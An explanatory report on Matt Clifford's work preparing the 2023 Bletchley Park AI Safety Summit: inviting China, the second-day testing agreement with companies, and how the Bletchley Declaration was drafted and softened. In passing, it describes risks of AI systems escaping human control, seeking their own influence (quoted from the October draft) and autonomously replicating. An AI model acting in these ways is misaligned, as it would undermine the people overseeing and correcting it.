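# Matt Clifford's role in the 2023 Bletchley AI summit: the invitation to China, the Bletchley Declaration and the AI companies' safety policies

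## The summit and the job Clifford was given

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The British government held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house where Alan Turing and others broke German ciphers during the Second World War. Governments, AI companies, academics and civil society groups attended. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, appointed Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a senior civil servant with long experience of summits, to prepare it. They had less than three months to draw up a guest list, produce a statement that both the United States and China would sign, and get the leading AI companies to publish accounts of how they handle the risks of their own models.

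### Frontier AI and the case for a summit

The summit's subject was "frontier AI", which the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions about chemistry, whereas a narrow one does a single job. In autumn 2023 the obvious example was GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. The definition sets no threshold of size or cost, and the models it covers change as AI advances. A model that counted as frontier AI at Bletchley would be far behind the frontier now.

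A week after the event, Clifford explained to MPs why such models urgently needed a summit. His argument, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), starts with money. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, and it was rumoured to have cost about $60 million to train. Clifford expected OpenAI and its rivals to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment behind them, which would be $600 million to $6 billion. More investment had so far produced more capable models. But nobody, including the developers, could predict what a particular model would be able to do, especially in specialised fields, and by default a very broad range of people would be able to use it once it was released. If a government waited, it might find out that a model could help make bioweapons only at about the same time as someone trying to make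 them.

The $60 million was a rumour and the multiple was a forecast, but the argument depends mainly on the claim about unpredictability, not on either number. If regulators could predict a model's dangerous abilities from its budget, they would have far less reason to hurry. Clifford also told the MPs that the risk from the models of the day was relatively low; he was worried about the next ones.

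The government chose to focus the summit on two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as someone using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, in which advanced systems stop acting in line with human values and intentions. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation mostly to other international bodies and to domestic policy. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' view that catastrophic but speculative risks were drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing. Clifford later described a broader programme to the MPs than the published introduction had. He said that bias was a safety risk and that one roundtable had opened with a demonstration of it, in which a model gave less ambitious advice when the user's wording hinted at a working-class background. The programme therefore seems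 to have widened somewhat between September and November.

Sunak decided to hold the summit. British policy had been to have existing regulators oversee AI with a light touch. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of that policy, ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022 increased fears that this would not be enough. In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he surprised them by turning the talk from economic opportunity to risk. He announced the summit on 7 June while visiting Washington, where he also sought President Biden's backing for it. BNN Bloomberg (2023) took this appeal as a sign of Britain's junior position.

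In the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, Sunak argued that no country could manage AI alone, and his officials added that leaving the European Union let Britain act faster. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford* some months after the summit, Clifford said Britain hosted it because Sunak believed there was a limited window of time and that the UK was small and nimble enough to use it. Sunak also wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI regulation, a phrase quoted in Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023). The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought he was partly motivated by his legacy.

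### The investor and the civil servant

After working at the consultancy McKinsey, Clifford founded Entrepreneurs First with Alice Bentinck in 2011. The firm recruits talented people who do not yet have a company, helps them find a co-founder and an idea, and invests in the companies they start. According to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*, its backers include Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, so Clifford had a business tie to the head of one of the laboratories that the summit concerned. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research and is loosely modelled on the American defence agency DARPA.

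Clifford entered AI policy through a new government unit, the Foundation Model Taskforce. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses.) Ministers committed £100 million to it in April 2023 and modelled it on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce, hoping to copy that unit's speed and freedom to make decisions. In June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named Hogarth, another investor, as chair. By then AI companies had promised the unit "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. Clifford writes on his website that he led the design of the taskforce, while TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024) credits him with helping to design it.

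The unit soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, as UKAuthority reported, and at the end of the summit the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* confirmed that the institute would make the Taskforce permanent. Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence beside Clifford, offered the MPs three reasons for having an institute: companies racing to market should not be left to judge their own models, the state needed to be able to evaluate models itself, and the science of evaluation was so young that public money could do a lot to advance it. He promised funding at the Taskforce's level until the end of the decade. In 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute.

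In early June 2023, before he was given the summit job, Clifford told TalkTV that even the short-term risks of AI were "pretty scary". The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) led with the possibility of AI being behind advances that "kill many humans" within two years. The IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns* noted that Clifford then said such headlines did not reflect his views. In his evidence in November, he was much less alarmed and gave a low estimate of the risk from existing models.

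The UK government appointed Clifford and Black on 10 August. According to its *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations*, ministers gave both the title of Prime Minister's Representative and the task of rallying "leading AI nations, companies and experts" behind a shared approach to the risks. The informal word for such a person is sherpa, after the Himalayan guides. Before the leaders meet, a sherpa talks to his counterparts in other capitals, finds out what each government can accept, trades drafts, and tries to leave as little as possible to argue over. Sherpas are normally officials, and the government remarked that Clifford was one of very few people from the private sector to get a post of this kind. He took a sabbatical from Entrepreneurs First to do it and kept the role separate from his chairmanship of ARIA.

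Black was the conventional choice. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Jonathan Black*, he had worked in the private office of two Chancellors of the Exchequer, served as press secretary to a third, and been one of Britain's principal Brexit negotiators. From 2019 to 2022 he was Deputy National Security Adviser and the Prime Minister's sherpa to the G7 and the G20. China belongs to the G20, so he had already done this work in a forum where China took part. Like Clifford, he came to the summit from outside the department that ran it. Dunton (2023), in *Heywood Foundation names latest fellow*, reported that he had been on special leave from the civil service since January 2023 for a research fellowship at Oxford. He was studying the overlap of national security and economic prosperity, which he told Civil Service World was probably the underlying policy problem for countries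 like Britain.

Clifford told ChinaTalk that he knew the AI field and the people in it, but that this was "a relatively narrow slice" of what countries and companies were discussing with Britain. He had come in asking what the UK wanted on AI and what it could trade for it. But the big technology companies were also unhappy about the Online Safety Bill, then going through Parliament, and this affected their dealings with the government on everything else. Clifford said a crash course in how decisions get made, in Whitehall and especially abroad, would have helped him. Black had two decades of experience of such decision-making. The government did not describe a division in which Clifford handled the companies and Black the countries, and Clifford worked on both.

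### Five objectives and about ten weeks

On the day of the appointment very little was fixed. Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, listed the open questions: the date, the guests, who in government was in charge, what the summit would actually deliver, and whether China could come. The UK government answered some of them on 4 September, when it confirmed the dates and published five objectives:

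1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action
2. a process for continuing international work on frontier AI safety
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
4. areas where countries could collaborate on safety research, including tests of what models can do
5. a showcase of how safe AI can do good around the world

These required quite different work from the sherpas. For the first, they had to negotiate a text that every government present would accept, which became the Bletchley Declaration. For the second, they needed other countries to commit to something after November, at the least to hosting another meeting. The third depended on the companies' consent, which states could not supply by agreeing on a text among themselves. For the fourth, delegates could name areas for research without binding anyone, although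 an actual joint project would require agreement. Britain could manage the fifth by itself.

Privately, the team hoped for less than the list suggests. Clifford told the MPs that in the summer the team would probably have settled for getting AI safety onto the international agenda as the main outcome. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Bletchley was more of a conference than a summit. He wrote that "summit" suggests exhausted leaders haggling over a binding text at four in the morning.

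The calendar was tight in any case:

- **10 August 2023:** the government named Clifford and Black.
- **4 September:** it published the objectives, and that week the two men began formal discussions with countries and companies.
- **2 October:** Clifford took questions from the public on X.
- **26 October:** Sunak gave his speech at the Royal Society.
- **27 October:** leading AI companies published their safety policies.
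- **1 and 2 November:** the summit took place.
- **8 November:** Clifford and Mian gave evidence to MPs.
- **10 November:** Clifford left the job.

Clifford told the MPs on 8 November that he had joined the department ten weeks earlier. He described the job to ChinaTalk as ten weeks' work and a two-week handover. By either account, he started in the second half of August, roughly ten weeks before the delegates arrived.

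### Who deserves the credit

Clifford writes on his website that he "led the preparations and negotiations" for the summit, and does not mention Black. TIME also says he led the negotiations. TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025) says only that he had "a key role in organising" it. The government consistently presented Clifford and Black as equals, naming Clifford first in August and Black first in September. Reuters also reported that both were chosen to lead the preparations, and Mian, who worked with both, told the MPs how good it had been to rely on the expertise of "Matt and Jonathan".

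The accounts that leave Black out are profiles of Clifford, which naturally give him the leading part. Black's own profiles are similar. The Ditchley Foundation's *Jonathan Black* lists the summit among his posts without mentioning a colleague, though it doesn't claim that he led the negotiations. The talks were closed, and Clifford declined to discuss their content when the committee's chair asked which points had been hardest to agree. "Led" is a fair description of Clifford's job if it means that he was one of two leaders.

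The sherpas did not make the largest decisions either. Sunak chose to hold the summit, and Martin credits him with the "very big call" of inviting China. In May, three months before Clifford took the post, Sunak also got the three laboratory heads to promise early access to their models, according to TIME. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, opened the formal engagement and met civil society groups. Clifford praised the civil servants in her department, who he thought were probably the best qualified in the world on the international side of AI after ten weeks of this work. The best evidence of what Clifford himself did is often his own recollection, including that of a trip to Beijing with other members of the summit team.

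## Who was invited, and what China was kept out of

Bletchley Park is a small venue, and in early October Clifford wrote on X that there would be only about 100 attendees. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), the places would go to ministers, academics, civil society and the heads of AI companies. Many startups and investors wanted to come, but Clifford said he would limit the companies to those "building the most powerful models", since they were the ones that needed scrutiny. The final list was less restrictive. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the confirmed guests as 27 governments besides Britain's, 46 academic and civil society bodies, seven multilateral organisations, and 40 companies and related bodies, including Sony, Palantir and the trade association techUK.

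The guest people argued about most was China.

### Getting Beijing to come

Clifford told ChinaTalk that the government decided early on that an international conversation about governing AI would not be credible if Britain didn't at least invite China. But one of the unnamed sources Chen and Goh (2023) quoted for Reuters just before the summit described a big discussion over whether to invite any Chinese officials, which ended in the view that leaving China out would be counter-productive. The source added that Britain had initially invited President Xi Jinping.

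Supporters of the invitation had somewhat different reasons for it. Clifford argued in The House's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety* that AI does not stop at national borders, so the conversation had to include some countries with which Britain has "profound differences". Jeffrey Ding, who studies China's technological capabilities, told Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that China and the United States are the two major developers of frontier models. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told City A.M., in *UK minister*, that it would not be safe to have one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for the rest of the world. This standard is much more demanding than Clifford's, because it requires countries to agree on a method as well as talk to each other. The summit did not meet it, since China had no part in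 the second day's testing agreement.

Clifford went to Beijing with other members of the summit team. He told ChinaTalk that the Chinese side was much more receptive than any of the team had probably expected. At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, the hosts gave a presentation on risk that covered autonomous replication (an AI system making working copies of itself) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Clifford was struck that he would expect nearly the same list in a post on a Western AI safety forum. He did not know how much of it had come from the West, but it gave the two sides a similar framework to start from.

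He also thought Britain had been lucky with the timing, because in autumn 2023 China felt very behind in AI and American limits on chip exports seemed to be working. By the time of the interview Chinese confidence had recovered, and Clifford was not sure that a summit in May 2024 would have achieved as much as Bletchley did. Bill Drexel, of the think tank the Center for a New American Security, suggested less friendly motives to Henshall. Talking about safety could give China time to develop its own AI, and if China's leaders thought they could not keep pace, strict international rules might at least slow the Americans down. Both Clifford and Drexel were guessing at Beijing's reasons from outside.

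China took until late October to accept the invitation. James Cleverly visited at the end of August, the first Foreign Secretary to do so in five years. On 18 September the state-run China Daily attacked Britain's wavering in *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023). Relations were bad on the British side too. When The Independent reported the invitation, it mentioned several security disputes, including the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. The Deputy Prime Minister, Oliver Dowden, confirmed on the morning of 26 October that China had accepted, as LBC reported in *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023).

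### The row in London

Sunak defended the invitation on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He argued that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, and said that inviting China might not have been easy but was right. He also conceded that he couldn't be completely certain the Chinese would turn up. His predecessor, Liz Truss, attacked the invitation in a letter hours later, according to Asian Lite (2023). Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) took Sunak's refusal to back down as a sign that he wanted Britain to lead on global AI governance and accepted that China was pivotal to it.

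Truss wrote that she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation. According to *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023), she argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control, that no reasonable person would expect it to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, and that the worries that led Britain to strip Huawei out of its 5G network should have applied here too. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, thought engaging with China only made Britain look weak. But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who also wanted a tougher line on Beijing, called the invitation broadly good news. He accepted that China might learn what others were doing and then act as it pleased, but he didn't want to exclude it before talks had begun.

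Truss's point about compliance was weaker because Britain was not asking China to take on obligations. As Clifford told MPs, the Bletchley Declaration was a public statement and created no obligations beyond that. Seely's worry was more practical, and the programme for the second day partly addressed it.

Britain first invited China's president, but Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister who had been at the Ministry of Science and Technology since December 2022. One of Chen and Goh's sources expected him to bring people from the foreign ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent. The academy and both companies are on the British guest list. Clifford remembered that China was very keen for its academics and some of its companies to attend, which the British had not taken for granted.

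Wu shared the stage at the opening session with Gina Raimondo, the US Secretary of Commerce. About two weeks earlier, her department had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Wu told the delegates that all nations have the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to those restrictions. Wu also defended the open release of AI models.

### Two tracks on the second day

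The government published the UK government's *AI Safety Summit programme* (2023) on 16 October, ten days before Truss's letter. The first day was for all the delegations. For the second, as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2023) set out, Sunak would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts", while Donelan, the Technology Secretary, met her counterparts from other countries separately. The sessions worked out like this:

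| Session | Governments | Main result | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | All 28 countries | Bletchley Declaration | Present |
| Day two, chaired by Donelan | Ministers from all 28 countries | State of the Science report | Present |
| Day two, chaired by Sunak | Ten countries and the EU, with nine companies | Testing agreement | Absent |

Outsiders found this confusing. Forrest and Devlin had reported in advance that China would not be invited to the second day. On the day, Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph, and when a journalist asked Sunak why China had been left out, he did not answer directly. China's science ministry then announced that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that day. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) listed possible reasons for his low profile: Britain wanted to present a united front, China had not backed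 the agreement on testing, or Wu was too junior for the group. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) wrongly counted China among the countries that had signed up to testing.

Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, asked Clifford about this a week later at the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Clifford replied that there had been no disagreement with China and no change of plan. He said the team had always intended to hold one session for "like-minded" countries, the government's term for the allies it admitted to the talks with companies, and that China had taken a full part in the other session.

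The evidence supports him on the planning. The programme had two tracks before China had publicly accepted. Forrest and Devlin already knew on 26 October that the second day would involve like-minded countries, and on the first day of the summit Dowden told Bloomberg TV that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. So China did not lose its place by refusing to sign something. The government could have avoided most of the confusion by explaining this at the time, but its spokesperson would not discuss individual countries' participation.

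Clifford gave MPs two reasons for the split. The first was jurisdiction. Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China, and Western companies did not serve customers inside it, so each side's governments had different companies to deal with. The second was security. The talks concerned "quite intrusive safety testing", and Britain wanted to hold them with countries that shared its values and had long co-operated with it on security.

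The second reason explains more than the first. China was one of 18 countries at Bletchley that were not parties to the testing agreement. The others included India, Brazil and Kenya, where American AI companies did have customers, and New Zealand, a close intelligence ally. Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain were not parties either, but the EU was. If jurisdiction had been the criterion, many of these countries would have had a claim to be included. Britain chose the G7 and the EU, plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore.

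Bell also asked what it would mean for the world if China stayed outside the testing. Clifford answered that China's existing rules for its own AI companies were much stricter than anything in the West, partly because a state without free speech has to restrict its models tightly. He thought China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime, though the standards might grow closer over time. He told ChinaTalk that the general approach had two layers: a global one, which the team had always expected to be thin, and a Western one, which was already thick and getting thicker. China stayed in the global layer, and the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists it as a participant in the summit the following May.

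### What the companies promised

Sunak's track had two sessions. According to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023), the first was for governments and international bodies, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video, and the second brought in the companies. Nine developers were invited. Seven had recently made voluntary safety commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Clifford's team added the French company Mistral, because it focused on open-source models and the team wanted that side of the argument at the table, and Elon Musk's xAI. All nine signed up. (The official text has ten names because Google and Google DeepMind appear separately.)

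Clifford's case for involving governments began with GPT-4. OpenAI had spent six months testing it before release, mostly with its own staff, and he thought that was responsible. But he argued that a private company does not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. He also argued that OpenAI had been able to take its time because it had no serious competitor, and that with the next model, every month of testing would delay the release to customers.

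The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the agreement in a chair's statement, the host's account of what a session concluded. Participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, both before and after release. Developers remained responsible for devising and running safety tests. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders also evaluate frontier models developed in their countries. They planned to pay for public testing capacity, share results where they safely could, and work towards common standards.

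Most of the nine companies were American, so this wording gave the US government the main responsibility for their models. Britain's new AI Safety Institute would depend on American co-operation and on the companies' goodwill.

When Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked whether the developers had agreed to give full access to their models, Clifford told her that the statement committed them to access "consistent with pre-deployment testing for extreme risks". The word "access" does not appear in the statement. Sunak, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. The promise of access therefore comes from Sunak's and Clifford's descriptions of the deal, and the published text commits the companies to less. The agreement was not binding. "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow,"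 Clifford told Butler, although he believed the companies had agreed to it in good faith.

Britain did not ask for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who has them run or alter a copy. Clifford's principle was that governments should test a model in the form the public will get. If a company offers only a chatbot, testers can use the chatbot. If customers can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data, testers need to be able to do that too, and if the company is going to release the whole model, they need the whole model. This is a sensible minimum for testing how ordinary customers could misuse a model, but it would not cover what a thief could do with stolen weights. Clifford said the institute's access was "logging-free", which protected the testers because the companies would not use their questions in any future version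 of a model.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised Britain early access to their models, as Sunak announced on 12 June in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023). A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was still unclear what they had agreed to share. In October Sunak spoke of privileged access as something Britain already had, but on 8 November Clifford told MPs that officials were still negotiating the formal agreements with the three companies. He called these documents hugely complex because they involved commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. Britain had some access by then, but five months after the announcement it had not settled the terms even with the most willing companies.

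Ciaran Martin, the former cyber security chief, wrote for the Blavatnik School of Government that the testing agreement was relatively thin on detail. Australia joined the agreement, but its Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, warned that voluntary commitments would mean little without more accountability, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023). Singapore agreed to build tests for frontier models jointly with the British institute. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme shows that the organisers of the May 2024 summit planned to ask a few participants to tell the leaders how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments, including on model safety. Because the agreement was voluntary, having to report to heads of government was one of the few forms of pressure available.

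### The groups that felt shut out

Two days before it began, more than 100 organisations and individuals called the summit a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents British unions, organised the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. According to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), the signatories complained that big technology companies dominated the closed-door event and that it focused on speculative risks. They wrote that the communities and workers most affected by AI had been marginalised. In the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, Kate Bell of the TUC said that AI was already helping to decide who gets hired and fired, but that working people had no say.

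Mian, Clifford's fellow witness, told MPs that some of the reporting was "slightly overdone". He said the supposed contest between civil society groups worried about present harms and technical organisations worried about extinction was "massively oversold". He pointed to the published guest list. Before the summit, officials had also held events with the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK.

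The list supports him on civil society, since it includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which all work on the harms AI is doing now. The Alan Turing Institute was also a guest, although British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* counted it among the letter's signatories. But the letter called civil society involvement "selective and limited", which is a milder charge than total exclusion and harder to refute with a list of names. Mian's reply does not help on the unions, because the list includes 40 companies and industry bodies but no trade union.

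## How the declaration was agreed and what it commits countries to

The countries at Bletchley announced their declaration on 1 November, the first day of the summit, so they must have settled most of the wording before the delegates arrived. By mid-October, about six weeks into the formal discussions, Clifford and Black had a nearly finished draft, and a copy had reached Bloomberg.

### From the October draft to the final text

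Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, quoted from that draft, which was dated 16 October. Officials were aiming to agree the final words by 25 October. The published text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), differs from the quoted passages in several places:

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
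|---|---|---|
| Safe and responsible AI | AI "must" be safe | AI "should" be safe |
| Size of the harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Source of the harm | "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | Systems "may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
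| What developers must keep safe | "potentially dangerous" capabilities | "potentially harmful" systems |

Most of these changes made the text milder. The negotiators removed the idea that an AI system might seek influence for itself and added a reference to alignment, which means getting a system to do what people intend. The draft had also ranked misuse and loss of control as the most significant risks at the frontier, but in the final text they are only substantial risks that "may arise". However, "serious" is if anything stronger than "significant", and Britain kept the word "catastrophic", which Sunak had pushed for.

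There is no public record of who asked for which change. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the European Commission wanted any agreed approach to fit the EU's AI legislation. The final text allows for "classifications and categorisations of risk" under each country's laws, and the EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into categories of risk. The phrase looks like a concession to the Commission, but it may have been in the draft from the start.

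### Three disagreements the text left open

Clifford would not describe the negotiations to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, but he named three big questions that remained unanswered.

One was open-source models, which their makers release in full for anyone to download and change. Supporters think this lets outsiders see how powerful systems work and stops a few American companies from controlling them. Opponents call it irreversible proliferation, because nobody can take back a dangerous model once it is released. Clifford said the issue had come up in both the communiqué and the roundtables, but the declaration does not mention it. Among the Chinese delegates, Wu Zhaohui defended open release, while Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a roundtable whose participants were particularly concerned about misuse of open models, according to the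 UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

Countries also disagreed about how much "safety" should cover. Clifford said there would be fierce debate over whether bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects were safety issues. The roundtable on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, though nobody could yet rule it out for future ones. Another roundtable the same day found that AI already in use posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". In an article for the Blavatnik School of Government, Ciaran Martin described a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" between people who feared extinction, optimists, and those like himself who saw separate, manageable security problems. The negotiators responded by including both kinds of risk in the declaration. One paragraph covers fairness, bias, privacy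 and deceptive content, and the next covers frontier AI. The countries describe work on each as urgent and do not rank them.

Clifford's third question concerned what he crudely called "AI takers and AI makers". Very few companies could afford to train the largest models, and all were then based in the United States, London or China. He asked whether so few firms should control something so powerful, and where poorer countries fit in. In the declaration, countries welcome policies that help developing countries build their own AI capacity, but promise no money or computing power. Separately, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced £80 million for AI work in Africa, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

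### What frontier AI means in the declaration

Clifford told the MPs that the meaning of frontier AI had been contentious before the process began, and he considered the first shared definition an achievement. The declaration keeps Britain's definition, which covered only general-purpose models, and adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". A system that only designs proteins might therefore count if someone could use it to design a toxin.

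Including narrow systems makes sense, since a narrow biological tool could be more dangerous than a chatbot, but it also makes the definition less clear. The text contains no test of which narrow systems are "relevant" and no measure of capability, so two governments could accept the definition and still disagree about whether it covers a particular model. This would be a serious fault in a law, but it matters much less here because classifying a model as frontier AI creates no duties.

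### What a signatory has to do

The declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, along with the risk that frontier systems will amplify disinformation. Countries affirm that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations. They encourage developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities, though the companies were not parties to the declaration.

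The countries agreed to identify risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them together. They also agreed to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries". This second part of the agenda requires little of them, as does the text generally. "Respective" means that each country makes its own policies. Countries collaborate "as appropriate" and recognise that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and laws. They say such policies include more transparency from developers, ways of measuring and testing models, and public sector expertise.

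The declaration imposes no legal obligations. Politically, a government that signs it has accepted that frontier AI calls for some policy on risk, and would look foolish if it later denied this. It could pass a strict law, set up a testing body or rely on voluntary promises from companies, and any of these would fit the declaration. The declaration sets no deadline or minimum standard, and governments need not report to anyone. If a government did nothing for years, others could complain, but the declaration gives them no procedure for doing so.

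In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* still listed the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to AI models among the gaps in British regulation. The declaration, which Britain had drafted, does not require such powers, so Britain did not breach it by going three years without them.

When Dawn Butler asked whether the declaration was binding, Clifford said it was a communiqué, "the sense of the countries", and not a treaty. He said the team had to keep it relatively high-level to find common ground with China. An enforceable clause on testing or licensing would have required the US, China and the EU to agree within about ten weeks.

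### Twenty-eight countries or twenty-nine

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the declaration in November 2023. The official list therefore has 29 entries, and some reports mistook all of them for countries. RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) also added the EU separately, counting it twice.

The figure of 29 is now correct because New Zealand, which was not represented at Bletchley, joined the declaration on 23 October 2024. Its technology minister, Judith Collins, called the text "an important international agreement" in the New Zealand government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*. The British government's page records that New Zealand joined. The page was updated on 13 February 2025, probably to add this line, since New Zealand joined after the page was first published. There is no sign that the other countries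 renegotiated anything.

### The science report and the next summits

Ministers from all 28 countries also backed a State of the Science report, an expert review of what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses. Britain had proposed an annual report when it circulated the October draft. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, agreed to chair it. Clifford cautiously compared it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Each country would nominate an expert to an advisory panel, preferably an academic rather than someone with large commercial interests, and a small secretariat in London would handle the clerical work. The report would summarise existing research and make no recommendations.

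Aaron Bell MP asked whether a report that 28 people had to agree on would be immediately out of date. Clifford replied that Britain had pushed for another summit in six months instead of twelve because of this worry. Bengio had felt he could finish something by then, and Clifford expected the next generation of models to come out just afterwards.

Bengio's team published an interim version in time for the Seoul summit in May 2024, where ministers looked forward to the final version before the summit in France. The final version was called the International AI Safety Report. By October 2024 the United Nations was planning a scientific panel that would build on the British-funded report, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The report has done more than the declaration's wording to carry out the first half of the agenda, probably because researchers could work on it without governments having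 to agree on a policy.

South Korea agreed to co-host a small, mostly virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host a full one after a year. Clifford told the MPs that Britain had pitched both as AI safety summits and that the hosts had accepted on that basis, though they would decide the content.

### What Britain did not get

According to Milligan and Deutsch, Britain had wanted follow-up meetings every six months. The first took place on time, but France held the next in February 2025, fifteen months after Bletchley, and India held its summit a year later. In the declaration, countries promised only to meet again in 2024.

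The countries also did not endorse Britain's taskforce as an international hub for testing models. The declaration mentions neither the taskforce nor the AI Safety Institute that replaced it. Countries instead supported "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research", which gives no country a special place. Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, announced an American safety institute in her opening remarks, as ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reported. A British hub for mostly American companies would have been hard to sustain once the United States had its own institute. Sunak welcomed the news and said he had wanted to work closely with the Americans, according to BNN Bloomberg. Other countries later copied the British institute, which gave Britain some influence, but this is different from sending it their models to test.

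### Was the text empty?

The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* dismissed the outcome as "a jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that the declaration would have no real impact on how anyone regulates AI, because the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and the G7's code of conduct all had more substance. She was right about the substance, since nothing in the declaration would have required any of those three to change.

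The declaration's defenders mostly valued it for other reasons. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) called it a remarkable feat to get China, the EU and the United States to sign one declaration when they seemed to agree on little else. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, thought the declaration was "warm words", but judged that the whole package, including the testing agreement and the science report, was at the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier. Clifford's claim that the United States and China had signed together "for the first time" needs qualifying, because he told the same MPs that the G20, to which both countries belong, already had a line on AI in its communiqué. Bletchley was the first such text about the risks of frontier AI.

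Clifford made a more careful case to ChinaTalk some months later. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, suggested that Bletchley had been the easy part, because getting people to agree that a new technology is a big deal is much easier than getting them to accept limits on it. Clifford thought that was fair, but argued that China's openness that autumn would have left nothing behind if nothing had been put on paper. "It's small, but it's important," he said of the agreed language, which he thought might act as a bridge to a time when the balance of power was less certain.

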